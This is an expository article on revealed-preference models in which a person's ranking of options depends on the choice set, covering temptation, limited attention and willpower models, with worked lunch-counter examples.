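# Preference orderings that depend on the choice set: temptation, memorability and costly information processing in revealed-preference models

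## Choice functions, revealed preference and random choice

In decision theory, a preference ordering ranks a person's options from best to worst. Standard theory treats this ordering as fixed, so someone who ranks tea above coffee does so whether or not the café also sells hot chocolate. Some economic models drop this assumption. In some of them, a tempting option makes temptation harder to resist. In others, a memorable option keeps people from recalling the others, or a long menu takes more effort to process than a short one. These models belong to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer people's preferences from their choices. This inference is much harder when the ranking depends on the available options than when it is fixed.

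### One preference, every choice

A *choice set*, or menu, is the set S of options available on one occasion, drawn from a finite collection. A *choice function* c picks exactly one option, c(S), from every choice set S, including sets the person may never have faced. A *strict preference*, written ≻, ranks the options without ties. It places one of any two different options above the other, and if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. A person *maximises* ≻ when c(S) is always the highest-ranked option in S.

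Suppose a lunch counter sells salad, a sandwich and cake. Four choice sets contain more than one option, namely the three pairs and the full menu. A choice function picks one option from each set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only six of them come from maximising a preference, because three options have six strict rankings and each ranking determines all four choices. For example, someone with the ranking salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake chooses salad whenever it is available, and the sandwich when the only options are the sandwich and cake.

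Those six choice functions satisfy the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, but the other eighteen do not. When choice is single-valued, the axiom requires that if c picks x from some set that also contains a different option y, then c never picks y from any set that contains x. Suppose the person takes salad from the full menu. The sandwich and the cake were both available, so under the axiom the person must also take salad when it is paired with either one. Only the choice between sandwich and cake remains open, and either choice completes a ranking. With three possible choices from the full menu and two from the remaining pair, six functions satisfy the axiom.

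Cyclic choices fail the same test. If the person takes salad over the sandwich, the sandwich over cake and cake over salad, then whatever she takes from the menu of all three is something she rejected when choosing between it and one of the others.

### Why economists infer preference from choice

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 to rid demand theory of utility, which he thought it did not need. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, quote his ambition of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Samuelson started from the bundle of goods that a consumer buys at given prices and income. If she buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, her purchase reveals A to be better than B. The weak axiom rules out any other purchase that reveals B to be better than A. He derived almost all the known restrictions on consumer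 demand from this condition.

Because budget sets are a special kind of choice set, a consumer choosing among three or more goods can satisfy the weak axiom on every budget and still have revealed preferences that run in a circle. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles in 1950 by extending the axiom from pairs of bundles to chains of them, and in doing so he proved that the theory was formally the same as the utility theory it was meant to replace. Bossert and Suzumura remark that, measured against the original aim, one might regard this as "a pathetic collapse", though they think people should have seen it coming. By 1948, Samuelson himself was writing that the consumer "reveals his preference pattern—if there is such a consistent pattern".

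In 1959 Kenneth Arrow simplified the problem by letting the choice function cover all finite sets, not just budgets. On that domain, the weak axiom alone is equivalent to the existence of an ordering that explains every choice. Amartya Sen later noticed that it is enough for the domain to include all sets of two and three options. The lunch counter example shows why the sets of three are needed, since only the full menu exposes a cycle among the pairs. The models that follow mostly work in Arrow's setting, with a finite list of options and choices from every subset of it. This requires data that are hard to get, since few people ever choose from every subset of a list.

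### What the inference takes for granted

If a person takes the salad, we can infer that she prefers it to cake only if she knew about the cake. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who uses a search engine and looks only at the first page of results. She picks the best option there, although the one she would have liked most is on a later page. An observer who knows the full list of results would wrongly conclude that she prefers the option she picked. Allowing for inattention without restricting it doesn't solve the problem. If a person may overlook anything at all, the observer can explain any choice by supposing that she ignored every other option, so her choice carries no information about her preference.

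The inference also requires that neither the options not on offer nor the ones she turned down affect how she ranks the rest. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, challenged the basis of this requirement. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", arguing that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking beyond the choices to the person's aims, values or norms.

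In his best-known example, a guest who finds one apple left in the basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple had there been two. Her choices are reasonable, yet they violate the weak axiom, since she picks nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other. In a second example, which *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses alongside the first, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home, because he learns something about the host from the choice set itself.

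One can reconcile both cases with a fixed preference. For the apple, Bossert and Suzumura remove the options that a norm forbids in a given choice set and let the person maximise over the rest. For the tea, one can redescribe the outcomes: "tea in a house where people take cocaine" is a different thing from "tea in a house that is presumably free of it", and a stable ranking of these finer outcomes explains both decisions. But an analyst who may redescribe every option for every choice set can explain anything. Rankings that change with the choice set raise the same problem. As Bossert and Suzumura point out in their longer work, if preferences may vary arbitrarily with the context, the hypothesis that people maximise them has no behavioural implications. A model therefore has to restrict *how* the ranking depends on the choice set, and most of the interest of these models lies in that restriction.

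### Random choice

Economists seldom see anyone's whole choice function, but they do see how often people choose each option. A *random choice function* gives, for each choice set S and each option x in S, the probability ρ(x, S) of choosing x from S. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one within each choice set.

These numbers can describe either a population, where each person may choose quite predictably and the variation comes from differences between people, or one person who is observed many times and does not always choose the same thing. The formal object is the same in both cases. *Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates the first reading with two shops. An economist knows how many people bought Italian wine in one and how many bought French cheese in the other, but not whether the people who bought French in one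 shop bought Italian in the other. Real data may well mix both kinds of variation, and *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that such data cannot test a theory like expected utility without some restriction on how the randomness arises.

The usual way to impose a restriction is to treat the frequencies as a mixture of several choice functions, with weights that add up to one. The probability of x from S is then the total weight of the choice functions that pick x from S. Those with positive weight are the *choice types*. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021), in *Progressive Random Choice*, note that such a mixture can reproduce any random choice function. A theory therefore rules out behavior by limiting which types may appear.

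In the *random utility model*, every type maximises a fixed strict preference. The model has been the standard rational account of random choice since work by Block and Marschak in 1960, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Suppose that half of the lunch counter's customers have the ranking salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake, 30% have sandwich ≻ cake ≻ salad, and 20% have cake ≻ salad ≻ sandwich. Their choices are then as follows.

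| Choice set | Salad | Sandwich | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, sandwich | 70% | 30% | – |
| Salad, cake | 50% | – | 50% |
| Sandwich, cake | – | 80% | 20% |
| All three | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In each column, the figure in the bottom row is no higher than any figure above it. This illustrates *regularity*, the property that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Every random utility model satisfies it, because a customer who likes the sandwich best on the full menu still likes it best when the cake runs out. Removing the cake can therefore increase the number of customers who choose the sandwich, but never reduce it. With four or more options, different mixes of preferences can produce the same table, so the mix cannot always be recovered from the frequencies.

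When choice frequencies violate regularity, they cannot have come from a population of people with fixed preferences who always choose what they like best. But the violation does not show that anyone's ranking changed, because noise that varies with the choice set can also cause it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) constructs an example with two people who choose at random, each with probabilities that respect a single ordering of the options in every choice set. The first picks x over y 20% of the time, and picks x 30% of the time when z is added. For the second, the figures are 70% and 80%. The average share of x rises from 45% to 55%, so regularity fails for the pair as well as for each person, though neither person's ranking changes. In what follows, each type chooses deterministically, which rules out this explanation, but an economist working with real data would have to consider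 it.

### The diner and the cake

A diner chooses salad when the counter offers salad and a sandwich. The next day the counter also offers cake, and she chooses the sandwich. Her choices violate the weak axiom because she chose each of the first two dishes once while the other was available.

Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, describe a similar dieter who skips dessert when the only alternative is a small piece of cake but takes the small piece when a large one is also on the menu. The large piece sets off a craving, and the small piece is a compromise. They also cite an experiment by John List in which people who could share up to $5 with a stranger gave $1 on average. When List also let them take $1 from the stranger, few did, but giving fell substantially and the average offer dropped to zero. Noor and Takeoka read this as a selfish temptation growing stronger.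 Participants may also have, as Sen's account would suggest, inferred from the new option what sort of game they were in. The averages alone are consistent with both readings.

Under fixed-preference theory, we can conclude little from the diner's choices except that she is inconsistent. If the cake weakened her resolve, she may still think the salad is best, and her choice of the sandwich may show what she can manage with cake in view. If the cake made her forget the salad, the same choice is almost no evidence of how she ranks the two. Her observable choices are the same either way, but an economist needs to know which explanation is true to say which lunch is better for her.

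The second question is whether a population that contains such diners can be recovered from choice frequencies. Sometimes their presence is obvious. Suppose that 30% of all customers, counted in the table among the 50% who put salad first, are really like her. They choose as the rest of that group does from every pair but take the sandwich from the full menu. The first three rows stay the same. In the bottom row, salad falls to 20% and the sandwich rises to 60%, which violates regularity because it is twice the sandwich's share against salad alone.

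In other populations, choice frequencies don't reveal her reversal. Suppose half the customers choose as she does and the other half rank cake ≻ sandwich ≻ salad. Customers then split evenly over each pair, and on the full menu half take the sandwich and half take cake. A population with no reversals, half with sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake and half with cake ≻ salad ≻ sandwich, produces the same frequencies in every choice set, so no amount of frequency data could distinguish the two populations.

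To choose between them, an economist has to assume something about which types can occur together. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu assume that the types can be ordered using a common ranking of the options, so that in every choice set one type's pick ranks at least as high as the next type's. Yildiz (2022), in *Self-progressive choice models*, asks which collections of choice functions always permit exactly one such ordered decomposition with every type drawn from the collection. The diner's own ranking shifts when cake appears, so the natural next step is to let the ordering that compares types depend on the choice set too.

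## What it means for an ordering to depend on the choice set

An ordering that depends on the choice set is a family of orderings, one for each set. At the lunch counter, each of the three pairs of dishes can be ranked in two ways and the full menu in six, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 possible families. Six of them are the fixed preferences of standard theory, in which the ranking of every pair agrees with the ranking of the full menu. In each of the other 42, the ranking of at least one pair reverses when the third dish is added.

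### The chooser's ranking and the analyst's ordering

A family of this kind has two uses in a model. It can describe the chooser's own preferences, in which case she picks the option she ranks highest in S. If the diner chooses this way, she ranks salad above the sandwich when those are the only dishes, and below it when there is also cake. An analyst can also use the family to compare one person's choices with another's. It is then called the *primitive ordering*, written >_S. Someone studying diets might order the dishes by healthiness, with salad first and cake last, whether or not any customer cares about health. Two choice functions are *comparable* if one of them picks, from every choice set S, an option at least as high in >_S as the other's pick.

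Choices reveal only the top option in the chooser's ranking, so 48 families of orderings produce just 24 choice functions. A customer might rank the sandwich above cake when those are the only two options, and cake above the sandwich when salad is also available. If she always takes salad when she can, her choices will never reveal this reversal. In the analyst's ordering, by contrast, the lower places matter too, because the two options being compared may well rank second and third.

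The analyst's ordering can also vary with the choice set while every chooser's ranking stays fixed. Suppose one customer has the preference salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake and another has sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake. Their choices differ only on the salad-sandwich pair and the full menu. If the analyst ranks the options by healthiness, the first customer does better on both sets, so the two customers are comparable. Now suppose the analyst moves the sandwich above salad on the full menu, perhaps because a sandwich is a more realistic goal when cake is available. The first customer still does better on the pair, but the second does better on the full menu. The two are no longer comparable, although their preferences and choices have not changed.

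Yildiz's theory of self-progressive models allows this second kind of dependence. In the April 2023 version of the paper, titled *Foundations of self-progressive choice models*, Yildiz writes that the primitive orderings can accommodate, for example, temptation costs and information-processing costs that "depend on the availability of more tempting or memorable alternatives". Memorability therefore affects these costs and is not a third cost. Yildiz contrasts these cases with risk attitudes, social preferences and prices, which may be unrelated to the choice set. In the July 2025 revision, Yildiz still lets the ordering depend on the available options.

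Yildiz describes the agents themselves as ranking the options by the primitive ordering, which slightly blurs the line between chooser and analyst. The agents can't all be choosing by that ordering, because if everyone took the top option in the same >_S, everyone would make the same choices and there would be no types to tell apart. In the formal definitions, >_S is used only to compare choices. Temptation may be a good reason to use a different ordering when cake is on the menu, but because everyone shares that ordering, only the customers' own rankings can explain why one gave in and another didn't.

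### Which costs can reverse a ranking

Write U(x, S) for the value of option x to the chooser when the choice set is S. Yildiz calls values of this sort set-contingent utilities. It helps to split U into a value u(x) that is the same everywhere and a cost k(x, S) that may depend on the set:

U(x, S) = u(x) − k(x, S).

One can split any U this way, so the formula assumes nothing yet. The chooser ranks x above y in S when the following difference is positive:

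U(x, S) − U(y, S) = [u(x) − u(y)] − [k(x, S) − k(y, S)].

If every option in S has the same cost, the cost difference between any two options is zero. The person is worse off for facing S and might pay to avoid it, but she ranks the options in it as she always would. If costs differ across options but each option's cost is the same in every set, the cost difference for each pair is constant, and she has a fixed ranking by u − k instead of u. Her ranking of two options can reverse only if their cost difference changes with the set by enough to outweigh the difference in u.

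Suppose that before any costs the diner values salad at 10, the sandwich at 8 and cake at 5. The table gives her values under three patterns of cost.

| Cost | Without cake | With cake | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on every dish, when there is cake | Salad 10, sandwich 8 | Salad 6, sandwich 4, cake 1 | Salad both times |
| 4 on salad and 1 on the sandwich, always | Salad 6, sandwich 7 | Salad 6, sandwich 7, cake 5 | The sandwich both times |
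| 4 on salad and 1 on the sandwich, when there is cake | Salad 10, sandwich 8 | Salad 6, sandwich 7, cake 5 | Salad, then the sandwich |

Only the last pattern produces the diner's reversal. The cake harms her more in the first pattern than in the third, taking her from 10 to 6 rather than to 7, but that harm doesn't show in her choices.

A cost can vary across options and rise as the set grows, yet fail this test because it doesn't reverse the ranking of any two options. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, the cost of choosing x is the temptation value of the most tempting option minus that of x, so adding the cake raises the cost of salad and of the sandwich by the same amount.

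A cost counts as constant only if every option in S carries it. If a customer can walk out without reading a long menu, walking out is the one option without the reading cost, so the long menu can change her choice by making her leave. U can represent forgetting if a forgotten dish gets a lower value than all the others. But the low value would then mean that the dish didn't come to mind, which isn't evidence that she dislikes it.

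### Any behavior fits some family

Nothing so far limits how U may vary with S, and without some limit, U can be made to fit any choices. For any choice function c, let U(x, S) be 1 if x is the option that c picks from S, and 0 otherwise. A person who chooses according to c then maximises U in every choice set. To get strict orderings, we can put c(S) at the top of the ordering for S and arrange the other options in any order. This works for all 24 choice functions at the lunch counter, including those with cyclic choices, and even if the person settled each choice in advance by rolling a die.

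A natural response is to use as few orderings as possible, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proposed in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would choose from every subset of N options, but not what the options are or why she chooses them. The observer looks for the smallest collection of strict preferences such that each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. If one preference is enough, the person is rational in the usual sense, and the explanation becomes less valuable as more preferences are needed.

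With N options in total, N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices. To prove this, let b be any option she does not choose from the full set. For each of the other N − 1 options, take an ordering that ranks that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from some set, the ordering that ranks her choice first explains it. If she chooses b, the set must lack at least one option, because she does not choose b from the full set. The ordering that ranks a missing option first explains this choice, since b is the highest-ranked option in the set.

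Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks to zero as N grows. (Even so, they found it hard to construct a function that needs that many for an arbitrary N, and an earlier version of the paper used projective geometry to do it for special values of N.) So when there are many options, a person's choices have a good deal of structure if they need only two or three orderings. With three options, we learn almost nothing from the count, because two orderings are enough for any behavior.

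The proof can also produce silly explanations. Applied to the diner, with salad as b, it gives the orderings sandwich ≻ salad ≻ cake and cake ≻ salad ≻ sandwich. Together they account for all her choices, but the second gives an implausible reason for taking salad over the sandwich, which is that she likes cake best and settles for salad when there is no cake.

Simple rules of choice can also require many orderings. A restaurant guest who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one rule based on one ordering, by price. Representing her choices as maximisation takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, where N is the number of wines, so a list of sixteen wines requires four. A voter who places candidates on a line from left to right and always picks the middle one requires many more. For N candidates, the number lies between N − 6√N and N − √N + 1, so 10,000 candidates would require at least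 9,400 orderings.

Another example from the same paper shows that it can be hard to tell from a description whether a person's ranking depends on the choice set. Someone chooses the most moral option unless it would hurt her own interests too much, in which case she chooses the most selfish one. Her choices can violate the weak axiom, because adding an option that is very moral but very harmful to her interests can make her switch from moral to selfish choice. If she instead turns selfish only when even the most moral option falls short of some moral standard, she still seems to switch between two rankings, but a single fixed ranking explains her choices. It ranks the options that meet the standard by morality and places the rest below them, ranked by self-interest.

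Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting orderings is crude. In one of their examples, from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a customer orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two orderings explain these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for the rest. The explanation appeals to us partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies. Kalai and colleagues call for more research on "structured" explanations of this kind.

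The lunch counter shows how much such a structure can add. Suppose a customer's ranking may depend on whether there is cake, but on nothing else about the menu. Then a single ranking must explain her choices from the three sets that contain cake, and only her choice between salad and a sandwich is free. That permits 10 of the 24 choice functions, namely the six with a fixed preference and four others, including the diner's. It rules out, for instance, a customer who takes salad from the full menu but cake when only cake and salad are available. A theory that allows two orderings without restricting when each applies permits all 24.

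Other models limit the set's effect on the ranking in different ways, before any choices are observed. Lim (2019), in *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice*, lets preferences depend on the set only through a reference point, and assumes that the usual axioms hold when the reference point is fixed. Sets with the same reference point therefore share a ranking, and choices can be inconsistent only across sets with different reference points. In a doctoral thesis, Petralia attaches one ordering to each item and ranks the items by salience, so the items in the set affect which ordering justifies the choice.

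### Can a changing ranking be reasonable?

Such a reversal can come from following a rule consistently rather than from a lapse. The guest who declines the last apple but takes one of two follows the same rule of manners each time, and the rule gives different answers for different baskets. Sen wrote, in a passage that Bossert and Suzumura quote, that "there is nothing particularly 'inconsistent' in this pair of choices". In terms of U, rudeness lowers the value of taking an apple when there is one but not when there are two, and a penalty that varies with the choice set in this way can reverse a ranking.

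*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's cases, in which a guest chooses first from a plate of cake. She takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when it holds only the small and the medium. She wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest piece.

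The man who stays at home when his acquaintance offers cocaine along with tea is reacting to what he learns about his host from the offer. The guest choosing a slice of cake is following manners and need not learn anything from the slices available. Informing people beforehand could separate the two mechanisms. If the man already knew about his host's habits, the added offer of cocaine should make no difference to his choice, whereas the guest's choice would still depend on the slices available, however much she knew.

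Sen's argument refutes the view that violating the weak axiom is enough to prove irrationality, but it doesn't show that the diner is rational. The polite guest would presumably endorse her rule before and after dinner, while a dieter may wish the cake had never been there. The pattern of choices is the same in both cases, so something other than that pattern must make one reasonable and the other regrettable, as Sen maintained. Kalai and colleagues agree with him this far. They say that an observer who knows a person wants to avoid looking greedy should include that in the description of the options, even if two orderings would be enough to explain her choices.

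### Redescribing the options

This suggestion leads back to defending a fixed ranking by describing the options more finely, which works for the apples as it did for the tea. Someone who ranks "one of several apples" above "nothing" and "nothing" above "the last apple" always follows one fixed preference. The same defense works for the slices, because the guest takes the next-to-largest slice from both the plate of two and the plate of three.

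This redescription captures the guest's motives well, arguably better than saying that her preferences changed, but it leaves the theory able to rule out less. Consistency axioms work by comparing choices from overlapping sets. The contraction property, for example, requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. After the redescription, the plate of two is no longer a subset of the plate of three, because the medium slice has become "the largest" on one and "the next-to-largest" on the other. The property therefore holds, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that it does so vacuously, since it no longer constrains how the two choices relate.

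If the analyst may include the whole choice set in each option's description, the lunch counter has nine outcomes instead of three dishes. Each pair gives two outcomes, such as "salad when the alternative is cake", and the full menu gives three. Each outcome occurs in only one choice set, so each of the 24 choice functions fits some fixed ranking of the nine. A utility defined on these outcomes is the same as U(x, S). A fixed preference over fully redescribed options therefore differs only in wording from an arbitrary ranking for each set, at least for choices from these sets.

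In 1975 Amos Tversky warned that without constraints on redescribing outcomes, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Philosophers have since proposed principles for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome would separate them only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objected that a reason that would make sense of someone's choices need not be the reason she made them. A guest who leaves the last apple may be absent-minded, and an observer who assumes she is being polite would then mistake an inconsistent choice for a consistent one. Baccelli and Mongin think the best available principle is to separate outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other. Applying it requires finding out what she prefers. Asking her may work for apples, but it is less promising in complicated cases where she has never thought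 of the options in the analyst's terms.

Beyond such a principle, Baccelli and Mongin want the redescription to belong to a worked-out theory, ideally one that implies the odd choice instead of merely allowing it. By this standard, they find Bossert and Suzumura's account of norms partly successful. In that account, the person maximises a fixed preference over whatever the norm permits. This connects the polite guest to a proper theory of choice, but the contraction property, restated for permitted options, again holds only vacuously in her case. Bossert and Suzumura also place almost no restriction on what a norm may forbid, so an analyst who inferred the norm from the choices could suppose that it forbids everything except what the person took. Their theory is testable when the analyst knows the norm in advance.

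The same goes for the apples. Suppose the analyst decides beforehand that the only distinction that matters is whether an apple is the last one. A guest who takes an apple from a basket of two reveals that she prefers "one of several apples" to nothing, so she must also take one from a basket of three. If she takes nothing, the good-manners explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. An analyst who allowed a separate description for every basket could explain that choice too.

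## Temptation costs that depend on the most tempting option

Models of temptation specify in advance which feature of a choice set can change a person's ranking. In the main models, that feature is a single number measuring how tempting the most tempting option is. Adding cake to a menu may change how a diner ranks salad and a sandwich, but once cake is available, adding a less tempting biscuit does not change that ranking further.

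### Choosing a menu before choosing a dish

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, treat lunch as two decisions. A person chooses a menu in the morning, when she isn't hungry, for instance by picking a restaurant. At lunchtime she chooses a dish from it. If she cares only about what she eats, and will choose accordingly, she values a menu by its best dish and never gains from removing dishes. But someone who expects to be tempted may prefer a shorter menu.

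The notation {salad} means a menu with only salad on it. If a person has the preference {salad} ≻ {salad, cake}, the cake must tempt her, since both menus include the salad. If she also has {salad, cake} ≻ {cake}, she must expect to choose the salad, because otherwise adding it to the menu would make no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer define self-control as having both preferences. She expects to resist the cake but would rather not have to. A person who expects to give in is indifferent between {salad, cake} and {cake}.

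Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom is *set betweenness*. If a diner finds menu A at least as good as menu B, then the merged menu A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B. The axiom is based on the assumptions that a dish she doesn't take can never make her better off and that only the most tempting dish can make her worse off. Whichever of A and B contains the dish she would take from the merged menu is at least as good as the merged menu, because dropping other dishes cannot increase temptation. Whichever contains the most tempting dish is no better than the merged menu, because the added dishes don't increase temptation.

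The axiom rules out some plausible preferences. If temptations add up, someone who can cope with a dessert trolley or a bread basket alone might find a restaurant with both worse than a restaurant with only one of them. A person who doesn't know in the morning what will tempt her at noon can also violate the axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude these cases to stay close to the standard model.

Their other three axioms come from expected utility theory, and to use them they let the options be lotteries over dishes. The preference over menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then mixing both with the same third menu, in the same proportions, preserves the preference. The four axioms hold exactly when there are two utility functions, both linear in probabilities, such that the value of a menu S is

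W(S) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum runs over the options in S. On a menu with a single dish the v terms cancel, so u is the *commitment utility*, the value of a dish she can't swap for another. The function v is the *temptation utility*. If she picks x, her self-control cost is max v − v(x), the temptation utility she gives up.

If a person sometimes exercises self-control and doesn't always want to commit, her morning preferences also determine u and v, except that one can add a constant to either function or rescale both by the same factor. The two functions share a scale because forgoing one unit of temptation lowers her utility by exactly as much as losing one unit of commitment utility.

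### Why a linear cost leaves the ranking alone

At lunchtime, the value of taking x from S is u(x) + v(x) − max v. The last term is the same for every dish in S, so it doesn't affect how she ranks them. She therefore chooses by the fixed ranking u + v and satisfies the weak axiom, however strong the temptation.

Suppose that at the lunch counter, salad has u = 10 and v = 0, the sandwich has u = 7 and v = 1, and cake has u = 0 and v = 3. The sums u + v are 10, 8 and 3, so she takes salad whether or not there is cake. But a menu of salad and a sandwich is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her, and adding cake lowers that to 10 − 3 = 7. Only her choice of restaurant can reveal this loss, because she eats salad either way.

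*Foundations of self-progressive choice theories* (Yildiz, 2022) gives u(x) + v(x) − max v as an example of a set-contingent utility with a temptation cost. The value of each option depends on the set, but the ranking doesn't, because the same max v is subtracted from every option in the set. A temptation cost therefore needs a different form to produce the diner's switch from salad to the sandwich.

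Gul and Pesendorfer already gave an example of such a form. They note that the fixed ranking relies on Independence, and that without it each option may have its own susceptibility to temptation, s(x), which multiplies the cost. If salad has a susceptibility of 2.5 and the sandwich 1, then without cake, salad is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the sandwich 7. With cake, salad is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and the sandwich 7 − 2 = 5, so the ranking reverses, although set betweenness still holds. They didn't develop the example, and most later models of menu-dependent temptation also weaken or drop Independence.

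### Costs that rise ever faster

Resisting a strong temptation may be more than proportionally harder than resisting a weak one. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe a person as a patient long-run self who can restrain a series of impulsive short-run selves at a cost. The basic version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, but it also has room for a cost that increases at an increasing rate. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, found axioms for a cost of this kind. In their *convex* model, a menu is worth

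W(S) = max [u(x) − φ(max v − v(x))],

where φ is increasing and convex and φ(0) = 0. Gul and Pesendorfer's model is the case in which φ is a straight line.

Suppose φ is the square function. When the menu has only salad and a sandwich, choosing salad means resisting one unit of temptation, so salad is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The sandwich is more tempting, so it has no temptation cost and is worth 7. Adding cake raises the temptation she must resist by two units for each dish, to three for salad and two for the sandwich. Salad is now worth 10 − 9 = 1, the sandwich 7 − 4 = 3, and cake 0. She switches to the sandwich as a compromise, as the diner did.

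Adding an option more tempting than the rest puts both dishes further behind the most tempting option by the same amount. With any convex cost, this raises the cost of choosing salad more, because salad was already further behind. The addition can therefore switch her choice from salad to the sandwich, but never the reverse.

Convexity conflicts with Independence because it makes a partial commitment reduce the cost of self-control more than proportionally. Suppose she has to choose between salad and cake, but a coin toss will decide whether she gets the dish she chose or a plain roll. Her choice now counts only half the time, so the temptation at stake falls from 3 to 1.5, and the squared cost of taking the salad falls from 9 to 2.25. Under Independence, it would fall only to 4.5. Under two of Noor and Takeoka's axioms, which they call Self-Control Concavity, mixing of this kind reduces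 the cost at least in proportion. Under another, if she can resist a temptation, replacing it with a weaker one never makes her worse off. A last axiom keeps part of Independence by requiring that her ranking of two-option menus, each mixed in the same proportion with a common sure outcome (here, the roll), doesn't depend on what that outcome is.

The morning preferences reveal the cost directly as u(salad) − W({salad, cake}), the difference in value between having salad for certain and having to choose it over cake. In the example, this is 10 − 1 = 9 under the squared cost and 3 under the linear one, although the person eats the salad in both cases. Under the squared cost, she would rather have a sandwich with no other option, worth 7, than choose between salad and cake, worth 1. A linear model with a stronger temptation would also imply that preference, so testing whether the cost accelerates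 requires several menus. Her preferences determine the curvature of φ over the range in which she resists, but where she never resists they show only that the cost exceeds the benefit.

### Cravings that depend on the menu

Cake might instead set off a craving that makes every tempting dish harder to turn down. This is the idea in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, where Noor and Takeoka let the most tempting option determine how heavily temptation weighs in the choice:

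W(S) = max [u(x) − ψ(max v) × (max v − v(x))].

Here ψ is a weight that never falls as the strongest temptation grows. For a given menu the cost is linear, so at lunchtime she maximises u(x) + ψ(max v) × v(x). Her temptation ranking is the same for every menu, and only its weight relative to u changes.

Let the weight be 1 when the sandwich is the most tempting dish and 3.2 when there is cake. Without cake, salad scores 10 and the sandwich 8, so she takes salad. With cake on the menu, salad scores 10, the sandwich 10.2 and cake 9.6, so she takes the sandwich from the full menu and salad when cake is the only alternative. These are the same choices as under the squared cost, but they depend on the weight that applies when there is cake. If it is below 3, she keeps taking salad. At 3.4, salad scores 10, the sandwich 10.4 and cake 10.2, so she still takes the sandwich from the full menu but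 takes cake when salad is the only alternative. Above 3.5, she takes cake whenever it is available.

For menu preferences, Noor and Takeoka retain a form of Independence for mixtures of two-option menus that share the same most tempting option, and add an axiom under which self-control declines as temptation grows. They also examine how far the weak axiom still holds for lunchtime choices. It must hold between any two menus that she finds equally good in the morning. To see why, suppose S and T are equally good, but she takes salad from S and the sandwich from T, although both options are in both menus. Taking the sandwich from S is no better than taking salad from S, which is as good as taking the sandwich from T. The sandwich is therefore no better in S than in T, so S must be at least as tempting as T. The same argument with the menus swapped shows that T is at least as tempting as S.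 Since the menus are equally tempting, the weights are the same, and so is her ranking.

Two further requirements, together with the menu axioms and a technical condition, complete the characterisation. First, the decision maker's self-control must not get worse when a weaker temptation replaces a stronger one. Second, she must correctly forecast her own choices. If she prefers a menu with a dish added, she must then choose that dish from it. A dieter who books a restaurant for its salads and always orders dessert fails this requirement. When the axioms hold, the data identify u and v up to scale and an added constant, and identify ψ over the levels of temptation that she sometimes resists.

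### Willpower as a limit

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2020), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, replace the cost with a constraint. A person has a stock of willpower w, and chooses from S by solving

maximise u(x) subject to max v − v(x) ≤ w.

The decision maker can take any dish whose temptation utility is within w of the most tempting one, and she picks the one she thinks best among these. The cost of resisting temptation is zero up to w and infinite beyond it, which is an extreme case of a convex cost. In a more general version, w may differ from option to option.

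With w = 2, she chooses salad over the sandwich, because the gap between them is 1. When cake is also on the menu, she can't choose salad, because the gap between salad and cake is 3, but she can choose the sandwich, because its gap from cake is exactly 2. She therefore takes the sandwich from the full menu, as she does under the squared cost. When the menu has only salad and cake, she takes the cake, unlike under the squared cost, because salad still exceeds her limit.

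| Choice set | Squared cost | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, sandwich | Salad | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Salad, cake | Salad | Cake | Cake | Salad |
| Sandwich, cake | Sandwich | Cake | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| All three | Sandwich | Cake | Sandwich | Salad |

At w = 2 she chooses salad over the sandwich, the sandwich over cake, and cake over salad, so her pairwise choices form a cycle. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom at w = 1 and w = 3. At w = 3 she always takes what she thinks best, while at w = 1 she chooses like someone who likes cake most, so an observer can't infer from these choices alone what she thinks is good for her. Her choices vary with her willpower in a regular way, which Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu use to order a population of people who differ only in w.

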